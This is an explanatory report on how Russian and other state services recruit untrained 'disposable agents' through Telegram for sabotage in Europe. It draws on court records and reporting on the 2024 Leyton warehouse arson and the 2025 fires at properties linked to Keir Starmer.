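# Remote online recruitment of disposable agents for sabotage and espionage

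## What a disposable agent is and why states began hiring strangers online

In March 2023 Poland's Internal Security Agency detained nine people it suspected of hiding cameras at railway hubs and beside roads that carried military aid to Ukraine. Mikhailov (2025) reports in *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage* that the network took direction from Russia and sent out its data over encrypted channels. If so, Russian intelligence officers did not need to enter Poland.

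Police forces and researchers use the term "disposable agent" for a person without intelligence training whom a state's secret service hires for one task or a few, and whose arrest does the service little harm. The handler, who assigns the tasks and promises payment, usually works from abroad under a false name. There is often an intermediary between them, such as a local organiser or a gang member. The work ranges from taking photographs to arson and attempted killing. Since about 2022, authorities in Israel, Ukraine, Russia and much of Europe have announced arrests for such work and blamed Russian, Iranian or Ukrainian services.

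Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, and the country's three federal intelligence services warned jointly that these recruits often don't know who their real employer is or what the crime is for (BKA, 2025). The *Handbook on the role of non-state actors in Russian hybrid threats* (2025), from Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that studies covert pressure by states, distinguishes disposable agents by how the intelligence service chooses them. It takes them "for availability rather than expertise", whereas it picks contract killers for skill and reliability and reserves them for important targets.

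The Moscow Times opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Soviet services never recruited agents intending to discard them. They gave untrained recruits simple assignments, hoped that some would become productive sources and accepted that others would fail. The article contends that Russian services still work this way, and that the label "disposable" distracts from recruits who have not been caught and are moving on to harder tasks.

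Some data supports the critics. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) examined 145 people involved in Russian covert operations and found that more than a third had taken part in several. The study's draft was titled *Russia's disposable agents*, but the published title replaced "disposable" with "low-level".

An agent whom a service employs several times can still be disposable, because the definition depends on how little the service loses when he is arrested. Vadim Krasikov, who killed a Georgian-Chechen exile in Berlin in 2019, went free in the prisoner exchange of August 2024. By contrast, Mikhailov writes that people accused of spying for Russia in Czechia, Germany and Finland got neither consular support nor legal help from Moscow. Moscow may have had another reason to withhold help, since helping an arsonist comes close to admitting who sent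 him.

### Which steps of recruitment drop out

In conventional recruitment, an officer finds a person with useful access, assesses their character and motives, arranges meetings, trains them and then protects them, often for years. In *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own*, Grossfeld (2025) examined how the textbooks of the KGB, the Soviet security service, taught this process. The textbooks told officers to study candidates thoroughly and build personal rapport, and they treated continuous personal contact as essential. The KGB gave foreign agents who recruited others extra training in communications and security. It supervised agents who worked for money or under blackmail more closely than other agents because it doubted their motivation.

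Recruiters who hire remotely still look for suitable candidates, but less thoroughly. *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025) reports that Russian services watch pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram for likely candidates, and that a single "like" can be enough to draw their attention. Recruiters then assess candidates by giving them a trial task. Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, that recruiters approach known criminals or people in personal or social difficulty, offer them well-paid work and begin with something simple. The handler learns from this first task whether the recruit will follow instructions, which is most of what the handler needs to know.

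Services that recruit online no longer meet, train or protect their agents. Grossfeld describes the resulting mistakes, such as recruits who went to photograph NATO installations with devices rented under their real names, or who wrote their assignments on paper and then lost it. The KGB made it a rule to watch its paid agents most closely, but a service that hires through Telegram relies mostly on paid agents and can barely watch them.

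The KGB also recruited hundreds of sabotage agents during the Cold War, some of them local criminals, and sent instructions by radio to agents its officers could not safely meet, according to the Moscow Times article. But Soviet-bloc officers recruited and trained their saboteurs in person, according to a summary of Czech archive findings published by KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London. Russian military intelligence used its own people for its biggest sabotage operations of the 2010s, the explosions at ammunition depots in Bulgaria in 2011 and in the Czech Republic in 2014.

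### What changed around 2022

For decades, the Russian officers who spotted and met agents typically worked from embassies. Diplomatic cover gave them a reason to be in the country and immunity if the host government caught them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled these officers in larger numbers than at any other time in recent history.

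In July 2022 Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said that somewhat over 400 Russian intelligence officers had been expelled since the invasion of Ukraine, roughly half of those working under diplomatic cover in Europe, according to The Moscow Times's *Half of Russian Spies in Europe Expelled Since Ukraine War*. That implies there were about 800 before the invasion. In November Ken McCallum, head of the domestic service MI5, counted more than 600 expelled officials, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. He called this the most significant strategic blow against the Russian services in recent European history, according to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). By October 2024 his total had passed 750, "a great majority of them" spies, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*.

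The number of diplomats expelled is fairly well established. The Russian news outlet RBC counted 670 expelled by Western countries and Japan between the start of 2022 and October 2023, according to ABC News' *Russia expels 6 British diplomats it accuses of spying*. Estimates of how many were spies are judgements by the services that wanted them expelled.

Expulsions achieve little if replacements can soon arrive, so visa refusals mattered too. Britain had refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on security grounds since 2018, when it expelled 23 officers after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. The Russians who stayed in Europe were watched more closely, but that surveillance does not cover locals with no link to an embassy. Hvylya's *Why Russia's civilian recruits are far harder to catch than professional spies* reports that the head of a new Dutch police unit against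 espionage told Politico that civilian recruits leave few traces.

Messaging apps and cryptocurrency made hiring strangers online workable. The German government told parliament in May 2026 that encrypted messengers, above all Telegram, had become central to recruitment, partly because of the expulsions and stricter visa rules (*Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)*, 2026). These apps offer a simple and comparatively safe way to find and hire people. Payment usually goes through cryptocurrency or online payment services, so the handler doesn't have to hand over cash.

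In *Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era* (2024), Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues attribute the shift to technology and expulsions together. They gave it the name most researchers use, the gig-economy model, in which a service offers separate paid jobs to whoever accepts. The timing suggests that technology alone was not enough. Telegram had existed since 2013 and Bitcoin for longer, but the surge came after 2022, when Russia had lost its officers and badly wanted to disrupt Western arms deliveries. Expulsions alone do not explain it either, because Iran also hires Israelis online, and it has had no embassy in Israel since 1979 and so had no officers there to lose. The common condition seems to be that a service urgently wants to reach a country it cannot safely enter.

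### The services and organisations involved

"Proxy" is the broadest term for a person or group that acts on a state's behalf without being part of it, from a disposable agent to a hired gang.

- The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service. Investigators have linked its Unit 29155 to sabotage and assassinations in Europe.
- The FSB is Russia's domestic security service, which also works abroad.
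- The SVR is Russia's foreign intelligence service, the heir of the KGB's foreign branch.
- The Wagner Group was a mercenary company led by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its former recruiters, who used to sign up fighters in poor Russian regions, now look for Europeans short of money, according to Western officials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026).
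- The IRGC is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its Quds Force runs operations abroad. McCallum has accused Iran, like Russia, of recruiting criminals to "do their dirty work", as ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise* reported.
- The SBU is Ukraine's domestic security service. Shin Bet is Israel's.
- Europol is the European Union's police agency.

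### Who ordered it: four kinds of evidence

An attribution is a finding about who ordered an act, and its reliability depends on the body that made it and the evidence behind it. States hire online partly to weaken that evidence. A state has plausible deniability when the visible evidence stops short of it. A German security source told OCCRP, a network of reporters, for its investigation *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* that "the long chains of middlemen" make it hard to tie a recruitment to anyone in particular. However, Schuurman found that careless security had sometimes exposed direct links between recruits and Russian officers.

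Court findings are the firmest evidence because defence lawyers have had the chance to challenge them. A conviction establishes what the defendant did and, where the offence requires it, what the defendant knew. It establishes much less about a handler who is never tried, and a court can convict an arsonist without deciding which intelligence service paid for the fire, or whether any did. Sensible charges in individual cases can also hide a campaign. *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that police investigate a warehouse fire as arson and the watching of a base as espionage or suspicious criminal activity. Another RUSI commentary, *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, adds that many recruits are Ukrainian, so treating the attacks as the acts of individual Ukrainians feeds the hostility towards Ukraine that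 the sabotage is meant to create. Germany cannot count its cases because its federal prosecutor's registers do not record whether a suspect was a disposable agent. The government told parliament that finding out would mean reading a huge number of files by hand.

Security services can see further up the chain, through intercepted messages and foreign partners, but they rarely publish their evidence. Readers have to take the conclusions on trust and pay attention to how certain the wording is. The joint German warning of 2025 said Russian services were "presumably" behind the recent sabotage, which is weaker than a finding. When members of parliament asked how many recruitment attempts the government knew of, it declined to answer even in classified form, and added that its refusal neither confirmed nor denied anything.

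Researchers' datasets show patterns that no single trial can, such as the age of recruits or how often a service reuses them. But the datasets take their attributions from courts, officials and the press, and repeat their errors. The Moscow Times article's complaint applies most strongly here, because the datasets include only the people and plots that came to light and so leave out successful agents. Incidents are also sometimes counted long after they happen. In February 2026 the ICCT (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC added 41 incidents to their list of Russian-linked attacks. Only twelve had happened since the previous summer. The other 29 were older cases that the researchers had newly identified, so a longer list does not by itself mean that attacks have become more frequent.

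Investigative journalists can talk to people whom a prosecutor would not call and can follow a network across borders. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026) reports that four European broadcasters traced a network that they connect with attacks in Czechia, Poland, Romania and Lithuania in 2024. The broadcasters say they used classified documents and interviews with dozens of investigators, intelligence officials and people close to the suspects. Much of that material comes from the security services themselves, though, and outsiders cannot check a leaked file. The OCCRP investigation shows the limits of such reporting. Its reporters obtained a chat with a Telegram account called "Privet Bot" and showed it to officials from five security agencies. Four said that it closely resembled cases they knew, but at the time nobody had tied the account to any act of sabotage.

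Governments at war have a further reason to publicise this kind of recruitment. In November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence announced that Russia was seeking spies and saboteurs in the European Union through Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord, for $1,500 to $3,000, according to UNN's *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord* (2026). The claim fits what German and Czech authorities say, but it also serves Kyiv, which needs Europeans to regard Russia as their own enemy and wants to deter potential recruits. Moscow denies organising sabotage in Europe and has a similar interest in publicising cases of people it says Ukraine hired. *Behind the lines* (2025), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, documents sabotage by both states. An arrest announced by either side is therefore good evidence that someone is in custody, but weaker evidence of who hired that person until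 a court or an independent investigator has examined the case.

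## The Leyton warehouse fire of 2024: a local organiser hired through Telegram

Shortly before midnight on 20 March 2024, two men from south London set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that two firms used to send parcels and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. Neither knew the order came from the Wagner Group. The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* in R v Earl and others, which Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb delivered on 24 October 2025, trace that order from a Telegram account to the man who poured the petrol.

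The judge found that Wagner had commissioned the fire, and that the Russian leadership had controlled Wagner directly since its failed mutiny of June 2023. According to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*, the barrister for Dylan Earl, the organiser, also called the handler a Wagner operative acting for Russia. This helped his argument that professionals had exploited a vulnerable young man. The involvement of a particular intelligence service is less certain. Kevin Riehle, an intelligence scholar who gave expert evidence, thought the GRU was likely behind the plot, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Russia's embassy in London denied any part in the fire, according to The Moscow Times' *6 Go on Trial Over London Arson Attack* (2025).

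### How the job passed from Earl to the arsonists

Earl was 20 at the time of the fire. He lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and ran a profitable cocaine business. On 23 June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel called "AP WAGNER CHAT", which had 47 other members, and was soon in touch with two profiles named "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike". The judge treats these as separate profiles, but Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* describes them as two usernames on one account. Earl wrote mostly in Russian, using Google Translate. He also sent Privet Bot a picture of himself holding his passport to prove his identity, according to CFJC Today.

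His first task came on 16 March 2024. Privet Bot told him that the warehouse's owners were helping Ukraine and asked for photographs and videos of them and the building, according to the BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner*. Small first tasks like this are usual, but the fire came only four days later.

According to the judge, Earl offered the arson to Jake Reeves on 20 March, the day of the fire. Reeves, 22, was a cleaner at Gatwick Airport and a heavy user of ketamine. Earl had found him in a Telegram group that put criminals in touch. Reeves later said that someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". He passed the job to Nii Mensah, a friend from college who was off work with an injured leg. Mensah messaged Earl that he could provide three people and a car, then brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius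 Asmena, a 19-year-old who was effectively homeless. Asmena found the driver, a 61-year-old man he knew through his mother. The jury accepted that the driver had not known what the others planned and acquitted him.

The prosecution accepted that, of the five men who arranged or carried out the arson, only Earl knew its purpose beforehand. A sixth defendant, Ashton Evans, bought cocaine from Earl and took no part in the fire.

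| Defendant | Who brought him in | Knowledge of the Russian purpose before the fire | Date of arrest | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Privet Bot | Knew | 10 April 2024 | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves | Earl | None; learned later and went on plotting | 18 April 2024 | 12 years |
| Nii Mensah | Reeves | None; learned later and considered more work | 19 April 2024 | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Mensah | None | 1 August 2024 | 8 years 10 months |
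| Ugnius Asmena | Mensah | None | 1 August 2024 | 7 years |
| Ashton Evans | Earl, for a later plot | Knew of the attack in advance, the judge found | 22 May 2024 | 9 years |

Earl's and Evans's prison terms include time for dealing cocaine, and Earl must also spend six years under supervision after his release. Earl had sent Evans part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire, and the judge concluded that Evans knew about the arson in advance. The jury, however, had cleared Evans of failing to report the arson and convicted him only of failing to report the plot that followed.

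The judge ruled that the arson had a terrorist connection whether or not the arsonist knew of it, so the other men's ignorance helped them only a little. Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under Britain's National Security Act 2023.

### The fire and the evidence it left

The four men bought petrol on the way. Security cameras recorded Rose splashing it outside the warehouse and lighting it while Mensah streamed the scene live to Earl. The stream showed Earl that the job was done, and prosecutors later had it as footage of the crime.

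Yevhen Harasym, a lorry driver resting in his cab beside the building, fought the flames with an extinguisher until he had to retreat. A block of offices with flats above stood five metres from the warehouse wall, and its residents had to leave in the night. One of them, who had a two-year-old son, told the court that she knocked on her neighbours' doors and screamed at them to get out. Eight fire engines and sixty firefighters dealt with the fire. Nobody was hurt. The firms lost nearly £200,000, and the judge put the overall damage, including repairs to the buildings, at about £1.3m.

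During the attack, Rose dropped a large knife that had his DNA on it. Traffic cameras and phone records showed the men's journey from south London in a car registered to the driver, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*. Local police first treated the fire as ordinary arson. Ten days later, a warehouse belonging to the same company burned in Madrid, and the counter-terrorism command took over the case after London officers learned of the second fire.

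Detectives arrested Earl, the organiser, before the men at the scene. His phone contained 5,702 instant messages and 3,629 videos, including films of the fire being started. The phone was the most damaging lapse in security, worse than the knife, because it belonged to the only man in Britain in direct contact with the handler. Even so, it could not lead detectives to a handler they could arrest. The judge observed that no Russian national had been exposed to discovery or capture.

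### A complaint about the work, and no full payment

About half an hour after the fire began, Earl's handler, Privet Bot, sent him a one-word message in Russian, "Excellent". But Privet Bot soon complained that Earl had "rushed into burning these warehouses without my approval", that a coordinated attack would have destroyed more, and that it was now impossible to pay. According to the judge, Earl's principals criticised the clumsy work and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

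The sums are hard to reconcile. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl was due £9,000. He told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves told a probation officer that he was to get £8,000. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the judge saw no evidence that he ever received it. If these accounts are right, the promises made further down the chain came to about three times the fee at the top. The men may have misremembered or exaggerated, since each was explaining himself before sentencing. But a middleman in such a chain can also promise money he does not have or does not intend to hand over. Earl could have paid them out of his drug profits. His phone held a screenshot of £58,425 in cryptocurrency and pictures of far more in cash.

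There is some reason to take the complaint seriously, although that first "Excellent" suggests it may have been an excuse to save money. Privet Bot went on to tell Earl that the next fire needed proper approval and that he must give the place and time in advance. Lotta Hakala, an analyst at Finland's security service, told the Associated Press that Russian services try to keep strict control by choosing targets and devices and demanding recordings, but that sometimes this "control does not hold". At Leyton the handler had chosen the target and could withhold the money, but Earl decided when to attack and a man he had never met decided who would carry it out.

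Earl received little training. Privet Bot recommended *The Americans*, a television drama about KGB officers undercover in the United States, and told him to treat it as a manual.

### The Mayfair plans

The unpaid men were furious but stayed involved. Within two days Privet Bot had another job for Earl. The plan was to kidnap Yevgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled Russian businessman and critic of President Putin who had driven medical aid to Ukraine, so that he could face prison in Russia, and to burn down his wine shop, Hedonism, and his restaurant, Hide, both in Mayfair, London. Earl arranged for a man to film both premises, and the judge thought the man had done so with some care.

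This time Reeves knew whom he was working for, and he boasted about it to a friend. He approached Mensah again and asked whether he knew anyone who would cause an explosion in Mayfair for £20,000 to £30,000. The fee again varied from person to person. Earl separately agreed a price of £25,000 with Evans, but the price list Earl had sent Reeves gave £5,000 each for the shop and the restaurant.

The two drug dealers also bargained over the method. Evans asked whether a fire would do instead of an explosion. Earl agreed, but warned that he would get no more than a quarter of the money unless the building burned down completely. Both said they did not want anyone hurt, although Earl noted that there were homes above the shop. There were 20 flats above it and 14 above the restaurant, whose bakery worked through the night. In other messages Earl discussed how a bomb could be made to injure people.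 A senior European intelligence official told the Associated Press that middlemen sometimes propose ideas, each more dangerous than the last. In this case the handler chose the targets, but the surviving messages show that Earl and Evans decided between themselves how dangerous the attacks would be.

Earl also tried to find someone to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic for £35,000, and offered money for intelligence to a man who said he was a serving British soldier. Privet Bot asked him about contacts among football hooligans and the IRA, and urged him to organise "partisan cells". On the day Earl was arrested, Lucky Strike suggested that he kidnap Nikolay Storonsky, the billionaire co-founder of the finance app Revolut, and make him transfer money, according to *Ringleader behind 'Russian-inspired' UK arson discussed kidnapping Revolut founder, court told* (Holden, 2025). Earl replied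 that a billionaire would have a lot of security, but he would look into it.

Earl's barrister compared him to the fictional daydreamer Walter Mitty and stressed that he never left his bedroom or met the people he recruited. The judge called that "rather an old-fashioned view". She accepted that Earl exaggerated his contacts and that his handlers sometimes realised it. She also thought his expressions of support for Russia might have been role play. But she rejected the claim that Privet Bot had groomed him, and found that his main motive was greed. She judged the Mayfair plans unsophisticated but very likely to have gone ahead if police had not arrested him. The Leyton fire supports this last finding, since Earl had needed only hours to get from an offer to the attack.

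### Privet Bot and the Grey Zone channel

Earl was answering a public advertisement, or at least writing to an account that advertised publicly. Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers, had been Wagner's mouthpiece since at least 2022, according to the judge. In 2023 and 2024 it published at least eight notices inviting people in European countries to join the fight against Ukraine's Western supporters by writing to Privet Bot. OCCRP also found the notices on smaller Telegram channels, Facebook, the Russian social network VKontakte and the gaming platform Steam. One notice, from 7 July 2024, presented footage of unrelated accidents as industrial fires that saboteurs had set in Romania.

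Three days after that notice, reporters from OCCRP and four other outlets wrote to the account as "Valeri Ivanov", an invented 26-year-old Estonian who worked as a part-time land surveyor and wanted extra money. Automatic menus asked for his language and country. A person then seemed to take over, which is possible because a Telegram "bot" is only an account with some automated features. The recruiter asked for proof of identity and accepted a forged document. He asked about Ivanov's military service and whether he had ever killed anyone or committed a crime, and thought it a pity that Ivanov was alone, because a group could do more. He offered $10,000 for destroying a tank or other modern weapon and the same for a murder. As a first step, Ivanov was to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a fuel depot to attack, the recruiter told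 him to suggest targets himself.

Earl's experience was similar in that he had to prove his identity and Privet Bot valued him partly for the people he could bring in. The exchange with Ivanov also shows that the recruiter would let a stranger choose even the target after a brief conversation.

The European officials who found the chat familiar did not identify who was writing as Privet Bot. A source in a German agency thought any of Russia's three intelligence services was capable of it, and described such agents as "cheap, fast and safe". Estonia's security service, KAPO, declined to discuss the account. Its spokeswoman said that the success of such attacks does not depend on how much property burns, because it is enough for people to panic and doubt the state. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, but it does not fit Privet Bot's complaints to Earl that too little had burned.

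British detectives had arrested Earl five months before OCCRP published its investigation, and found the account's messages on his phone. The connection became public only with his case. Tobin and Holden, reporting on the trial, identified Earl's contact with the account that OCCRP's reporters had tested. Earl's arrest did little to interrupt the recruiter, who was still interviewing candidates in July, three months after police had caught his London organiser.

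Grey Zone's author died in Mali in late July 2024 while fighting alongside Russian mercenaries, according to *Grey Zone eliminated in Mali together with Russian mercenaries and the FAMa* (Kolesnyk, 2024). The channel stayed up, but Telegram restricted it in several EU countries that September, after the journalists had asked about it. Telegram said that no EU authority had reported the channel through the official procedure. *Drug dealer who organized Russia-linked arson attack in UK jailed* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the Privet Bot account was defunct by October 2025.

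### Former Wagner recruiters as intermediaries

Before the mutiny, Wagner recruited online through at least thirty Telegram channels for its regional recruitment offices, according to DFRLab's *Another Battlefield* (2024). Its former recruiters now use that experience to find saboteurs in Europe. European Pravda's *Media* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, says Western officials believe the GRU uses them because it usually wants at least two layers of people between itself and an agent, and Wagner's recruiters had long worked for it in this way. The officials say the FSB relied more on criminal networks and diaspora communities, which were less effective at recruiting in large numbers. These assessments come from anonymous officials, but the Leyton record agrees with them on the role of Wagner's channels.

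If the GRU did order the fire, there were at least four people between it and Rose: the Wagner recruiter, Earl, Reeves and Mensah. Each could reach someone the previous one could not. A recruiter abroad could not have found a friend of Reeves's from college, let alone an acquaintance of Asmena's mother who owned a car. But each also chose whoever was available, and passed on less about the purpose of the job. The men who arrived at the warehouse did not know what was inside it or why anyone wanted it burned, and one had brought a knife in case of trouble.

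The officials told the *Financial Times* that such intermediaries give Russia scale at low cost but make its operations less competent and less secret, and that the authorities have stopped more attacks than have succeeded. Earl's carelessness shows that these problems can begin with the first recruit. They grew worse below him because the handler could not vet people he did not know existed. After the Leyton fire, Privet Bot demanded to know the place and time of the next one, but the judge's remarks record no demand to know who would set it.

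## The fires at properties linked to Keir Starmer, 2025: small tasks, escalation and payment

Roman Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian construction worker in south London, did odd jobs for his handler for about seven months before he set fire to anything. Dylan Earl's handler moved faster, asking him for photographs of a warehouse just four days before it was on fire. Lavrynovych was 21 when he started three fires in five days in May 2025. He set fire to a car that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had once owned, then to the door of a building where Starmer had once lived and the door of a house that Starmer still owned. *Arson attacks on Starmer property plotted by Russian-speaking 'El Money'* (Pennink, Grandjean and Murphy-Johns) reports that police recovered more than 300 messages between Lavrynovych and the handler. The messages show in unusual detail how a stranger can be led from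 minor jobs to a serious crime.

### From posters to arson

In autumn 2024 Lavrynovych was writing in Telegram groups that he wanted "a job, any job". An account with the initials EL was advertising in the same groups, offering £500 to anyone who would print and put up 40 leaflets. Davis (2026) published the advertisement in *The Starmer arson plot*, written for HOPE not hate, a British anti-racism group. Lavrynovych saved the contact in his phone as "EL Money".

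The posters he put up promoted Direct Action, which presented itself as a British far-right movement. According to Charter 97's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, he photographed the posters and sent the pictures to EL, and they later appeared on Direct Action's Telegram channel as evidence of support. Direct Action's organisers were almost certainly in Russia. Davis points to their stilted English and a screenshot showing the Russian original of one of their posts.

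In December 2024 Lavrynovych sprayed graffiti on an Islamic community centre in south London for £20 and the cost of the materials, according to Nation.Cymru's *Starmer arson accused tells court he was offered £3,000* (2026). He also sprayed vehicles with black paint and could expect £500 for a single car, the intelligence scholar Daniela Richterova wrote in The Moscow Times. When an online acquaintance warned him that "the cheese is free only in a mousetrap", Lavrynovych replied that this was England and no one cared.

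In April 2025 EL asked Lavrynovych to put up posters in Southall, an area of London with large Hindu, Sikh and Muslim communities. The posters connected mosques with crime. EL told him to work at night in a mask and gloves. Lavrynovych told the jury that he refused because he thought the job was propaganda and that he might be caught. Until then, he said, EL had not minded when he refused a job.

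EL then offered Lavrynovych £3,000 in cryptocurrency (£2,000 according to Richterova) to burn a car and film it. Lavrynovych said that he refused at first, and that EL told him he had "better do this job" because EL knew where he lived (Sky News, *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian did a bad job*).

| Date | Task | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Print and put up 40 leaflets | £500, in the advertisement | He put up posters and sent photographs |
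| December 2024 | Spray graffiti on an Islamic community centre | £20 and materials | He did it |
| Before May 2025 | Spray cars with black paint | £500 for one car | He vandalised vehicles |
| April 2025 | Put up posters in Southall | Unknown | He refused |
| 8 May 2025 | Burn a car and film it | £3,000 | Car destroyed, two seconds of film, no payment |
| 11 and 12 May 2025 | Set fire to the doors of two homes and film it | Thousands more if the fires made national news | Both doors burned, no payment |

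The pay rose unevenly. Lavrynovych got a twenty-fifth of what the advertisement had promised for leaflets, even though the graffiti he did was a crime. The largest increase came with the car fire, which was priced at six times the rate for painting a car and 150 times what he had earned at the community centre.

Lavrynovych did not want to go alone, so he asked his friend Stanislav Carpiuc, a hotel worker, to film the fire. Carpiuc said he called the plan "pure stupidity", according to Vibe 107.6's *Construction worker accused of Starmer arson claims he was at pub*, but he put Lavrynovych in touch with Petro Pochynok. On the night, Lavrynovych set the car on fire and handed Pochynok his phone. Pochynok saw what was happening, filmed for two seconds and ran off.

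The car, worth about £17,500, burned out completely. A distant handler has little besides film to go on, and EL still called it a bad job because the clip did not show a burning car and might not be genuine. He sent Lavrynovych back to film more, but someone had moved the car by then, and EL did not pay.

In the early hours of 11 May Lavrynovych set fire to the entrance of a house divided into four flats, and a resident had to escape onto the roof. The following night he set fire to the front door of Starmer's house while the prime minister's sister-in-law and her family were in bed upstairs. Smoke filled the stairway and she struggled to breathe. The fire brigade came quickly and nobody was injured.

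After one of the fires, EL complained that there was "not a single article". When reports appeared, he told Lavrynovych that he would now receive his crypto. EL revealed the target only after the last fire, writing that Lavrynovych had attacked the home of "a very high-ranking individual in Britain" and needed to leave London. EL promised him money for a week's expenses, a new phone and, if the police detained him, a lawyer.

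Detectives arrested Lavrynovych on 13 May, the day after the last fire. They had linked him to the scenes through security cameras, and they later matched a pair of his trainers to the white spirit used on the flats, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced over arson targeting Prime Minister's properties* (2026). On 17 May they arrested Carpiuc in the departure lounge at Luton Airport as he waited for a flight to Romania.

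### What the court found and who EL might be

In June 2026 a jury convicted Lavrynovych and Carpiuc of conspiracy to commit arson. It also convicted Lavrynovych over the two house fires and acquitted Pochynok (Crown Prosecution Service, *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties*, 2026). Lavrynovych got seven years in prison and Carpiuc two.

In the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Roman Lavrynovych, Petro Pochynok, Stanislav Carpiuc*, Mr Justice Garnham found that Pochynok had not known what he was going to help with, but that Carpiuc had. He found that Carpiuc's most significant part was trying to collect the money, although nobody had ever promised him more than £100. He also found that Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared who had owned the car, and called him "a useful idiot" whom EL used for an agenda he knew nothing about.

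Garnham accepted that Lavrynovych had at times been too poor to feed himself properly, that he wanted money for his father's medical treatment in Ukraine and that his intellectual functioning was low. He did not accept that EL had told Lavrynovych the homes were empty. Anyone standing in those streets at two or three in the morning could see that people probably lived there.

The court did not name any state. Burrows (2026), in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, reports that Garnham described EL as "a man or group about whom we know very little" and told the jury not to speculate about him. The prosecution had charged ordinary arson offences, so it did not need to show who EL was or what he wanted.

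Two police officers gave different but compatible assessments of whether Russia was involved. Helen Flanagan, head of counter-terrorism policing in London, said there was "no evidence to suggest that this was a state-backed threat". She did think that the person giving the orders wanted to frighten the prime minister and cause unrest, according to Sky News' *Two found guilty over arson attacks on car and homes* (2026). Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation before he retired, told Burrows that EL was likely to be in Russia and that his methods were "very similar" to those of Russian intelligence. Flanagan was describing the evidence police had gathered, while Murphy was judging how closely the plot resembled Russian methods.

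Journalists went further than either. The BBC found evidence that EL may be Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old with links to Russia's foreign ministry, according to NV's *BBC links Russia to sabotage campaign behind Starmer arson plot*. Davis, who worked with the BBC, is more cautious. He connects Lyukshin to an account that posted in Direct Action's channel, but accepts that exactly who ran the EL account may never be known. The Insider's *"Young Russian diplomat" behind the 2025 arson attacks* adds that Lyukshin and his father, a foreign ministry adviser, are registered at a site where the SVR housed employees. The address suggests the family may have ties to the SVR, but it is weak evidence of who wrote to Lavrynovych. Lyukshin had not answered The Insider's questions when it published.

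The *Financial Times* concluded that EL was in Russia and closely aligned with NoName057(16), a pro-Kremlin hacking group that the United States has called a "state-sanctioned project", according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*. Even if that is right, an intelligence service may not have ordered the fires. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia, told the newspaper that such groups mostly do not act on behalf of the authorities, and that many members consider themselves patriots. The Russian embassy rejected any link. In June 2026 the British government would not tell Burrows whether it blamed Moscow. The published evidence that the handler was in Russia is good, but the evidence that the Russian state ordered the fires is weaker.

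### The general sequence, and why recruits go on

Handlers usually first advertise to many people at once, and they check very little about those who answer. RUSI based its study of sabotage financing largely on a workshop in Warsaw in November 2025, and some participants had posed as recruits on Telegram. The recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, verified nothing and offered a list of tasks to choose from. A small paid job typically comes next. The recruit sends a photograph or film to prove he has done it, and the handler offers something more serious for more money. At the end the handler pays in full, pays in part or disappears.

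Why the recruit keeps going is harder to establish than what the handler gains, and the common explanations have uneven support.

One possible explanation for the escalation is commitment. Social psychologists have long described a "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Richterova describes the small assignments as a way of drawing recruits deeper in, and the seven months of cooperation between Lavrynovych and EL fit that description. But Lavrynovych refused to put up posters only weeks before he burned a car, which is hard to explain if each job simply made the next one easier. A fee of £3,000 better explains why he refused one job and accepted the other, and so would a threat, if there was one.

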